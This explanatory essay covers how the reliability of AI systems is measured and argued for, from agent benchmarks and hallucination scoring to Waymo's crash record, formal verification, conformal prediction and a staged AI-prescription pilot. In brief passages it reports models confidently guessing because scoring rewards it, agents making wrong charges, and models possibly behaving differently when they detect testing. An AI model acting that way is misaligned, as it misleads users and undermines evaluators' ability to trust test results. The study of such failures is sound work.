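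Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while overall reliability rose only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's limited set of actions makes consistent behaviour easier, but they don't rule out other explanations.

Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Most models handled faults and changed formats well. Rewording caused more trouble, particularly on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead an agent to run a different search.

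Calibration improved more clearly, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident. On τ-bench, all the agents remained overconfident, and for most of them, setting aside their least confident results raised accuracy no more than setting aside results at random. Discrimination did not improve noticeably on GAIA, and it got worse in some of the newest models. A company using an agent with good calibration but poor discrimination could roughly estimate how many of its results were wrong, but not tell which ones.

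The most recent leading models broke fewer rules on τ-bench. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all the models.

Part of the inconsistency may come from the way the researchers ran the models. Wherever they could, they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, to zero. Most of the remaining variation in those runs would come from technical causes such as rounding. Reasoning models do not offer this setting, so the researchers ran them with their developers' defaults, which may allow more random variation. Several of the newest models are reasoning models, so the comparison may understate how much consistency has improved. But many customers also use those defaults, and inconsistent answers are a problem for an airline whatever causes them.

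Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow sample of what agents do, and that they tested only one set of supporting software on each. Safety was judged by a language model, which makes mistakes. With only 26 airline tasks, each task accounts for almost 4 percentage points of accuracy. The finding that reliability has lagged behind accuracy is better supported than any comparison between two models.

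### Whether enough capability would bring reliability

Rabanser and colleagues defend measuring reliability separately against the objection that more capable models will become reliable anyway. They accept that a model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can correctly report complete confidence. But they consider this irrelevant in practice, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder ones.

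The formula for outcome consistency shows that the objection is partly right. For an agent with average accuracy $A$, the lowest possible consistency is $(2A-1)^2$, which occurs when the agent is equally likely to fail on every task. This minimum is 0.04 at 60% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%, so high accuracy does force consistency up. But an agent with 95% accuracy might succeed five times out of five on 95% of tasks, if it always fails on the same ones, or on an average of only 77%, if it is equally likely to fail on every task.

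Accuracy on a benchmark places no such limit on robustness, because the benchmark contains only one wording of each request. It also does not limit how harmful the remaining failures are, and showing that severe failures are rare enough is a separate and difficult statistical problem. So the objection is strongest for consistency on familiar tasks and weak for the other kinds of reliability.

Some users do not want all of these properties. A writer looking for ideas, for example, would not want the same ten suggestions every time. Rabanser and colleagues say that users should weight the measures to suit the purpose, and that an agent working alone needs higher reliability than one whose work a person reviews. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant, but that failure rate is unacceptable if no one supervises it.

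### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

A network that is unsure can decline to answer. Pan and colleagues count this as reliable behaviour when the network lacks the information it needs, but most benchmarks give it no credit. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this way of scoring helps explain why models confidently state falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

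Under ordinary scoring, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. If a model has a chance $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ points on average, which is never less than 0, so the model should always guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, compares this to a multiple-choice exam in which a wild guess may be right but a blank earns nothing.

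A benchmark that counts only correct answers rewards guessing. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 questions out of 100. The first declines to answer the remaining 30 and scores 70. The second guesses, with a 10% chance of being right each time, so on average it scores 73 and gives 27 wrong answers. It ranks higher even though the first model gives no wrong answers. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth could give partial credit.

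They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold $t$, and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above 0 only if $p > t$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. At the 75% threshold, the model that guesses would score 73 − 27 × 3 = −8, and the cautious one would still score 70.

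The rule works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. With a threshold just below 90%, the network that is right 75% of the time when it reports 90% confidence would answer those questions and lose about 1.5 points per question on average (0.75 − 0.25 × 9 = −1.5).

Ideally, the penalty for a wrong answer would reflect the harm it does. Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical for a general benchmark because the harm depends on how the model is used, so they suggest stating a confidence threshold, even a somewhat arbitrary one. A hospital knows how it will use the model and could set the threshold itself. It might accept a guess about which clinic wrote a letter but require near certainty about an allergy.

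Their argument shows that the scoring creates an incentive to guess, but not how much of models' guessing it causes. Evidence from training supports part of their account. An OpenAI chart that Kalai and colleagues reproduce shows that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after learning to predict text, and less so after reinforcement learning. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that rewarding models only for right answers often worsens calibration and increases wrong answers in other subjects.

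The same study tested a remedy in which the model states its confidence with its answer, and the reward includes a penalty based on the Brier score. If the reward is $y - (c-y)^2$, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a wrong answer earns −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%. A model that reports its true chance $p$ of being right earns $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average, so it still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. In the experiments, calibration improved substantially while accuracy stayed high, including on kinds of questions not used in training.

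### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis publishes a guessing rate for leading models, based on a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* calls it the "hallucination rate" and defines it as

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partly right answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}.$$

If a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 wrongly and declines 20, its rate is 20/40, or 50%, because the rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. The share of all its answers that are wrong is lower, at 20/80, or 25%.

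The firm's October 2026 article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high reasoning effort, and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. Its November article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The settings affect the result. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was only 4% at medium effort.

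Guessing rates have changed quickly. Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier Google model, guessed 88% of the time by the same measure, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. In October, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so later figures are not strictly comparable with earlier ones. Still, changes this large within a year suggest that frequent guessing is avoidable in language models.

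A model can have a low rate without being able to answer many questions correctly. A program that answered "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of 0%, just as an agent that always fails has perfect consistency. LFM3-1.7B, a model with about 1.7 billion parameters, had the third-lowest rate on the revised test, at 8%.

Artificial Analysis therefore also reports a net score, which adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. By the formula of Kalai and colleagues, that penalty makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best net score, 67 out of 100, and got 79% of the questions right, which implies that it answered about 12% wrongly. Its guessing rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, was therefore roughly 57% (12 of 21).

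A user sees only the answers a model gives. About 13% of Fable 5.2's answers were wrong (12 of every 91), leaving aside partly right ones. A model that knew only 40% of the answers and had a guessing rate of 11% would answer about 7% of the questions wrongly, which is 14% of the answers it gave. An answer from either model would be about equally likely to mislead a user, despite their very different guessing rates.

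## Why reliability is hard to establish in complex domains

If a hospital tests its dosing network on 1,000 records and finds no dangerous doses, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Testing more records would lower that limit, but it would not help if the records left out the situations that cause errors, if staff misread correct answers, or if the developer replaced the network a month later.

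### Failures too rare to count

The 0.3% comes from the rule of three. If a system fails on a share $p$ of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% limit is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so the limit is about $3/n$.

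Aircraft designers commonly aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one machine, or 34 years for 10,000 machines running side by side.

Two papers from 1993 made this problem well known among software engineers. Littlewood and Strigini showed how little a clean record reveals about the future. If someone starts out regarding all failure rates as equally plausible, and the system then runs for $t_0$ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another $t$ hours without failing is

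$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

If the only evidence of a system's reliability is that it has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours without one is 50%, and the chance that it will run for another billion is about one in a million. Greater confidence requires other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works.

Butler and Finelli considered whether engineers could avoid the problem by combining several less reliable programs. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, both will fail once in a million cases. But if the second program fails in 10% of the cases where the first does, both will fail once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times as often. Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible experiment could establish independence at the levels required. Pan and colleagues describe the same problem in AI agents,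 which tend to fail together when they are built on the same model.

Road deaths are more common than aircraft failures, but still rare per mile. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

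More ambitious claims require far more driving. Kalra and Paddock found that a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%. If the fleet's death rate were 20% below that of human drivers, it would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it was safer. That would take the same 100 cars about 500 years.

Testers can reduce the miles they need to drive by staging dangerous situations in a simulator. If these situations make a fatal crash 1,000 times as likely, 275,000 simulated miles could replace 275 million real ones. But testers would need to know this factor, which depends on how often such situations arise on real roads and how closely the simulation matches them.

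More data can solve this problem when failures are common enough. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough evidence that driverless cars match the human rate. By 2015, Google's driverless cars had covered only about 1.3 million miles, too few to compare their injury rate with that of human drivers. The project later became Waymo, whose cars have since driven far enough for that comparison.

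### A good record and a freeway ban

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over that distance, these rates amount to about 180 crashes instead of 1,020, a reduction of 82%. The figures also imply about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths instead of 58.

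An independent study supports the result for injuries. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It reports 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker. Even if Waymo's cars had never been in a fatal crash, 271.3 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

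On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three cars had entered a construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November, and the next day another had tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It also paused driverless freeway trips in its other markets.

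Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, lists 13 cases from April and May in which its cars entered freeway construction zones. Some drove past ramp-closure signs, and others drove between the cones. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

The good record and the ban are compatible, partly because they concern different roads. Waymo's comparison uses human crash rates from ordinary streets and excludes freeways, where its cars began carrying passengers in California only in November 2025. The record also counts injuries, so a dangerous mistake such as driving into a closure doesn't affect it if no one is hit.

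A system's overall failure rate is an average over the conditions it meets,

$$r = \sum_k w_k r_k,$$

where $r_k$ is the failure rate in condition $k$ and $w_k$ is the share of miles driven in that condition. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake once per million miles on ordinary roads and once per thousand miles near freeway construction. If one test mile in 100,000 is near construction, the overall rate is 1.01 mistakes per million miles, and the problem is almost invisible. If the share in use is one mile in 1,000, the rate doubles to about 2.

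A company that knew its cars' crash rate in each condition could calculate the average for any mix of conditions. Waymo does something similar when it adjusts the human crash rate to reflect which parts of each city its cars use. But it lacks the data to adjust for the time of day, and its record contains almost no evidence about driving in snow because the cities in its comparison get little of it.

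The construction-zone incidents also came in clusters. Five cars made the mistake on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 5 November. Cars with the same software can all make the same mistake at the same closure, so their miles are not independent, although the rule of three assumes they are. A large fleet's record is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than the same number of independent miles would be.

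Testers would have learned how the cars behave near freeway construction by driving more miles there, but not by driving more miles on city streets. Additional data can therefore solve this problem if testers know which conditions to include, but in a complex domain nobody can list them all beforehand.

### Mistakes on easy cases

People who supervise a system often concentrate on the cases that look difficult, so they can miss mistakes in cases that look easy. Suppose a network processes 1,000 hospital records and doctors check its output on the 200 that look hardest. If it makes 20 mistakes on those and 10 on the other 800, the doctors can catch at most 20 of the 30 mistakes.

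Zhou and colleagues studied this mismatch in a 2024 *Nature* paper on the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families of language models. Their tasks included addition, anagrams and geography. The models made more mistakes on questions that people found harder. But the researchers found no range of easy questions where either the models made no mistakes or people could reliably spot them. Larger models with more training to follow instructions also avoided fewer questions and more often gave plausible wrong answers.

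Those models are old, but newer ones show similar mismatches. Without tools, Claude Fable 5 failed nearly all of ActiveVision's picture questions, which people found easy. The coloured-grid puzzles that are hard for recent models are also often not the ones that are hard for people.

Some failures occur where people would see nothing to do, such as during silence in a recording. Biecek and Samek describe a 2024 study of Whisper, an OpenAI speech transcription system, which found that it invented sentences in about 1% of transcripts. Of these inventions, 38% contained harmful or violent language. The problem was worse for people with aphasia, a language disorder, because Whisper filled their long pauses with made-up statements. A tester choosing difficult recordings might include strong accents and background noise but not think to include silence.

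More data can help establish a model's reliability if it comes from models' own mistakes. Different models tended to struggle with the same coloured-grid puzzles, so questions that other models got wrong are likely to test a model better than questions that people find hard.

### People as part of the system

Testing a model alone can give a misleading idea of how well people will do with it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten, and had to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do, such as seeing a doctor or calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use any source they liked.

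In Bean and colleagues' trial, the models working alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%, on average. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure.

When the models were tested alone, they received the full written scenario, while participants had to decide which details to mention. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that people often left out important information or got it wrong, according to Nature Asia (2026). The models' advice was also sometimes misleading. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

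The participants were imagining an illness, and someone who is actually ill might describe it differently. The three models are also several generations old, and a newer one might be better at asking for missing details. A higher score on a medical examination would not show that it is better at this, because examination questions already contain the details. Tests with simulated patients did not predict the results either. More data can solve the problem only if it comes from trials with real users, which are slower and more expensive than benchmarks.

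People are also part of systems that look fully automatic. Waymo's remote staff can step in when a car has trouble, so Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, objects to calling the cars autonomous. He says there are "a lot of human components behind the scenes" (quoted in Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo's crash record therefore reflects both the software and the staff, and the same software might have a different record with fewer staff per car.

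Adding a human supervisor does not always solve the problem. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety warns that people who supervise partly automated cars can lose concentration because the work is monotonous, and that many trust the technology too much. A hospital that wants to rely on doctors to catch its neural network's mistakes should therefore measure how many they catch during ordinary shifts.

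### Disputed and late answers

Measuring a failure rate requires someone to decide what counts as a failure. IIHS began with reports of every incident that companies had to record, some as minor as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Human drivers rarely report such incidents, so the researchers judged from written descriptions which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They selected 22% of 736 crashes on public roads. Their study, *Rise of the machines*, calls this manual method unsustainable as fleets grow.

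The definition of a crash can change the result considerably. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two analyses also cover different years, so the definition may not explain the whole difference.

The human crash rate is uncertain too. Waymo's comparison assumes that 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers go unreported. Without that correction, its cars would have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers instead of 82%. Its cars have fewer injury crashes by either estimate, but driving them more miles would not show which estimate is closer to the truth.

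In medicine, experts may disagree about the right answer. Suppose a network makes yes-or-no decisions with a true error rate of 0.1%, but the hospital tests it against an answer key that is wrong 2% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the network will disagree with the key on about 2.1% of cases. A network with five times as many real errors would disagree on about 2.5%. A larger test would measure these percentages more precisely, but it would not show which disagreements were the network's errors. The hospital would need a better answer key, which it might get by having several doctors review each disputed case.

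Sometimes the right answer exists but is not available until later. Waymo uses police reports to confirm serious injuries, and marks a case as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. If a network wrongly clears a patient of cancer, the tumour may not become apparent for years. Waiting would reveal the error, but by then the hospital may be using a different network.

The outcome of a network's recommendation does not always show whether the recommendation was the best one. If a doctor gives the dose a network recommends and the patient recovers slowly, nobody learns whether another dose would have worked better. More records of the same kind would not show this, so the hospital would need a trial that gave different doses to similar patients.

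### Changes after testing

Developers often change a system faster than testers can collect evidence about it. Reimer told Fortune that Waymo's constant changes to its software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that earlier versions drove. For example, if a fleet drives 20 million miles between updates without a death, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 15 deaths per 100 million miles for that version, nearly 14 times the human rate in 2013.

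Combining the miles of several versions gives a much lower limit, but this assumes that no update made the car more dangerous. That may be reasonable for a small change to the route planner, but much less so for a new obstacle-recognition system. More miles from old versions would not test this assumption.

New evidence is also needed to show that a correction works. After the construction-zone incidents in April and May, Waymo changed its software to recognise such zones better, slow down near them and give them higher priority. According to NHTSA, every affected car had the new version by 29 June. Three cars entered the closure on Route 101 more than four months later, so the correction was incomplete. Outsiders cannot tell how much it helped without knowing how many construction zones the cars passed safely before and after the update.

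A system can also become less reliable without any change to the model. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current and the technician follows it, although no individual component appears to have failed. A hospital could have the same problem if it adopted new dosing guidelines but left the old ones among the documents its network searches.

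The human standard that a system is compared against can also change. The United States had 1.73 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 and 1.09 in 2013, and Kalra and Paddock attribute much of the fall to better vehicle design. A driverless car that matched the 1994 rate and never improved would have caused nearly 60% more deaths per mile than human drivers did in 2013.

Continued monitoring can reveal many of these changes, but only after they have begun to affect results, and rare failures may take years to appear. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently in use, which makes its test results weaker evidence of its reliability.

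## Guarantees, safety arguments and staged deployment

Besides test results and monitoring, a hospital can use proofs, which can cover inputs that nobody has tried, and a gradual launch, which can limit the harm from mistakes that no proof or test ruled out. All of these methods rest on assumptions, which the hospital would have to check against its own patients and staff.

### Proofs about every nearby input

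Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a network meets a stated requirement for every input in some range. For an image classifier $f$, the usual requirement is that no small change to a picture $x$ changes the class:

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \leq \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any one colour value. This matters because attackers can often fool an ordinary network with changes too small for people to see. Trying every altered picture is impossible. Even a picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and if each could move up or down by two steps, there would be $5^{3072}$ versions.

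Verification programs instead calculate limits on what the network can output. Suppose a tiny network has one input $x$ between 0 and 1, and answers "horse" whenever the score

$$s = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x - 0.5) + 0.2$$

is positive. The first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so the score cannot be lower than 0 − 0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3. That limit is too loose to prove anything, because the two terms never take those values together. Splitting the range at 0.5 solves the problem. Below 0.5, the second term is 0, so the score is at least 0.2. Above 0.5, the first term is at least 0.5 and the second at most 0.5, so the score is again at least 0.2. The network therefore always answers "horse". In a large network, the number of pieces can double with every further split, which makes exact verification expensive.

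*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 verification programs on 30 sets of problems. The table shows some results for α,β-CROWN, the winner. A violation is an input that breaks the requirement.

| Network's task | Parameters | Proved | Violation found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
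| Classifying sentences sent to chatbots | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Classifying small pictures, older design | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifying small pictures, transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifying large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size alone does not determine what a program can prove about it. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but it has a simple structure, and some of its 18 problems altered only one pixel. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet α,β-CROWN could not decide 77 of their 200 problems within 100 seconds each. This problem set excluded the easiest pictures, so the program would do better on a random selection. Even so, modern language models are based on transformers, and Kimi K3 has about 20,000 times as many parameters as VGG-16.

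Proofs also take more computing time when a network is accurate enough to be useful. Ladner and colleagues report a separate exercise in which α,β-CROWN spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 problems. It failed to finish 2,994 of them, and those alone took almost 35 days of computing. The networks had been specially trained to make proofs easier. One classified 83.5% of pictures correctly, but the program could prove for only 66.0% that the classification was correct and would stay correct if pixel values changed by up to two steps out of 255. For another network, trained to withstand changes of eight steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

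How far a proof can be trusted also depends on the program that produced it. In the competition's main track, the fourth-placed program gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. False proofs are hard to catch because another program has to find a violation to expose them. The tenth-placed program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than the winner, but it made ten mistakes elsewhere. Its results on the transformer problems don't show whether its proofs were sound, because the designers had left out pictures with known violations. The organisers want programs to eventually supply proofs that a separate checker can verify.

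Even a sound proof covers only the stated requirement. A proof that small changes to a picture do not change a network's classification can hold even when that classification is wrong. Such a proof would also not have ruled out the network's reliance on the source tag, because pasting the tag onto a photograph of a car changes many pixels by large amounts.

Proofs are more informative when a network has a few meaningful inputs. The aircraft networks have five, so the requirements can cover ranges of flight situations instead of only inputs close to one example. One set of 194 problems in the competition included networks whose output should rise with their input, and α,β-CROWN proved every requirement in the set. A hospital could try to prove that its network never lowers the dose when only the patient's weight increases, and never recommends a dose above a fixed maximum.

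Ordinary language is harder to cover. For the chatbot problems, a language model turned each sentence and its paraphrases into lists of numbers. The verification program then checked a small classifier, but not the language model itself, on every point in a box around those lists. Some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, so a violation there might never occur in use. An unexpected paraphrase might also fall outside the box and so would not be checked.

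### Guarantees from added noise

Randomised smoothing can provide a guarantee for networks too large or complicated to verify exactly. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The program makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and returns the class that the network chooses most often. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the network chooses the top class with probability $p$ above one half, no change smaller than

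$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. The inverse normal function, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, gives the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies. For $p = 0.99$ it is 2.33, so with $\sigma = 0.5$ the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The formula comes from the worst possible case, in which a flat boundary separates the top class from the rest. Moving the input a distance $d$ straight towards that boundary lowers the probability of the top class to

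$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

which reaches one half when $d = R$. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other boundary allows a smaller change to succeed.

A radius of 1.16 covers only small changes to an image. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values, which run from 0 to 1. Turning a single black pixel white changes three values by 1 each, a distance of $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$, which is outside the guarantee. If a change within the radius were spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical photograph, each value could move by only about 0.003, less than one step on the usual 0-to-255 colour scale.

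More noise gives a larger radius but hides more of the picture, so accuracy falls. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee correct answers for 49% of photographs at a radius of 0.5. The guarantee applies to the vote over noisy copies, not to the original network's answer. It is also statistical, because the program has to estimate $p$. If all 1,000 copies get the same class, the radius for $\sigma = 0.5$ is 1.23 at 99.9% confidence, and with 100,000 copies it rises only to 1.91.

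### Sets of answers with a promised coverage

Conformal prediction produces a set of answers with a guarantee of how often the set will include the right one. It does not show that an answer is stable. The method works with any network, and one of the programs in the verification competition uses a version of it to handle larger networks, but its guarantee is then only probabilistic.

Suppose a hospital wants 90% coverage for a network that suggests diagnoses. It takes 99 past cases that the developers did not use in training and gives each a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the correct diagnosis. The hospital uses the 90th smallest score as its threshold, because $0.9 \times (99 + 1) = 90$. If that score is 0.8, the set for each new patient contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.2. For example, if the network gives three diagnoses probabilities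 of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, the set contains the first two.

The guarantee requires no assumption about how the network works. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks. The score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct diagnosis. Sets from a poor network have the same coverage as those from a good one, but they are larger and less useful.

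The 90% is an average over possible sets of calibration cases as well as over patients. With 99 calibration cases, the true coverage varies between thresholds with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so an unlucky hospital could get 84% coverage.

Average coverage can also meet the guarantee even when the sets often fail for one group. Suppose 90% of patients are adults, whose sets are right 95% of the time, and the rest are children, whose sets are right 45% of the time. Overall coverage is the guaranteed $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.45 = 90\%$. If the hospital then opens a children's ward and half its patients are children, coverage falls to 70%. The guarantee no longer applies after this distribution shift, because it assumes that new patients come from the same mixture as the calibration cases. Calibrating separately for children would help, if the hospital has enough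 of their records.

Acting only on sets with a single diagnosis creates a similar problem. If 60 of 100 patients have such sets and 8 of those are wrong, while 2 of the 40 larger sets omit the correct diagnosis, overall coverage is still 90%. But the hospital would act on the wrong diagnosis for 8 of the 60 patients, or 13%.

### Written arguments for safety

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Its authors divide the main claim into smaller claims, give evidence for each and explain why the smaller claims together support the main one. A good case also records doubts, so that a reader can see what might make the argument fail. Part of a case for the hospital's dosing network might look like this:

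| Claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The network rarely recommends a dangerous dose | No dangerous doses in 1,000 random records | The rate could still be 0.3%, and patients may change |
| Doctors stop most dangerous doses | Doctors caught 45 of 50 planted mistakes | They may have been more alert than usual |
| Few dangerous doses reach patients | 0.3% × 10% = 0.03% | Doctors may miss the same unusual cases as the network |

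The safety argument is the calculation in the last row, and it depends on an assumption that neither experiment tested. Writing the assumption down gives the hospital a reason to plant mistakes in unusual records too.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg and colleagues, 2023) presents a complete safety case for SMIRK, an experimental emergency brake that uses radar to detect something ahead of a car and a deep network to decide whether a camera image shows a pedestrian. Another component rejects images unlike the training data. The case connects the braking system's safety requirements to requirements for the data, the network and the tests. Its scope is deliberately narrow, and the tests took place in a simulator, so it does not show that the brake would be safe on public roads.

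Pan and colleagues recommend a similar document, a "reliability case", which would also list the changes that make its evidence out of date. A developer that updates its system every few weeks would have to revise the argument just as often.

Critics point out that people who write safety cases usually want to reach a favourable conclusion. The engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that this encourages them to look for supporting evidence, and that analysts should instead look for ways a system could be unsafe. One example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had left more than 40% of the hazards unresolved and had missed the serious fire risk. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway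 because it had flown for 30 years. Independent reviewers with the time and authority to reject a case can reduce this bias, though they depend partly on the developer for information.

### What 500 clean prescriptions would show

Developers can also gather evidence in real use while people limit the damage from mistakes. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. Adults submit photographs of their faces and answer medical questions, and the system chooses from a list of approved treatments applied to the skin. It cannot prescribe tablets or treat severe acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that the pilot has three stages of review by doctors:

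1. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the system issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. After that, a doctor reviews a sample every week.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) says the second stage covers 500 patients, which could mean 600 in all. A clean record would show about the same thing either way.

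If doctors found no harmful prescriptions among 500 independent patients, the rule of three would put the true rate below about 0.6% at 95% confidence. This would be useful evidence against a common problem, since a system that gave 2% of patients something harmful would have a $0.98^{500}$ chance of a clean record, or about 1 in 24,000. But a rate of 0.6% would still mean about 600 harmful prescriptions among 100,000 patients. A severe reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 would have a 95% chance of not appearing among the 500. Ruling out a rate that high at the same confidence would take about 30,000 patients without such a reaction.

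These figures assume that doctors notice every harmful prescription. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 1.2%. A doctor who reviews a prescription on the day the system issues it cannot see a reaction that develops weeks later. The result applies to adults with mild or moderate acne who chose to use the app, so it would not justify adding drugs to the list the system can prescribe from.

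The definition of "clean" also matters. Nolla Health reported that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. At 96% agreement, doctors would disagree with about 20 of 500 prescriptions. Most of these disagreements may be harmless, such as differences of opinion about acne creams, but someone has to decide which ones count as failures, preferably before seeing the results.

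Weekly sampling can catch a new problem, but slowly. Suppose a doctor checks 50 prescriptions a week and an update causes mistakes in 1% of them. The chance of seeing at least one mistake is about 39% in the first week and 92% after five weeks.

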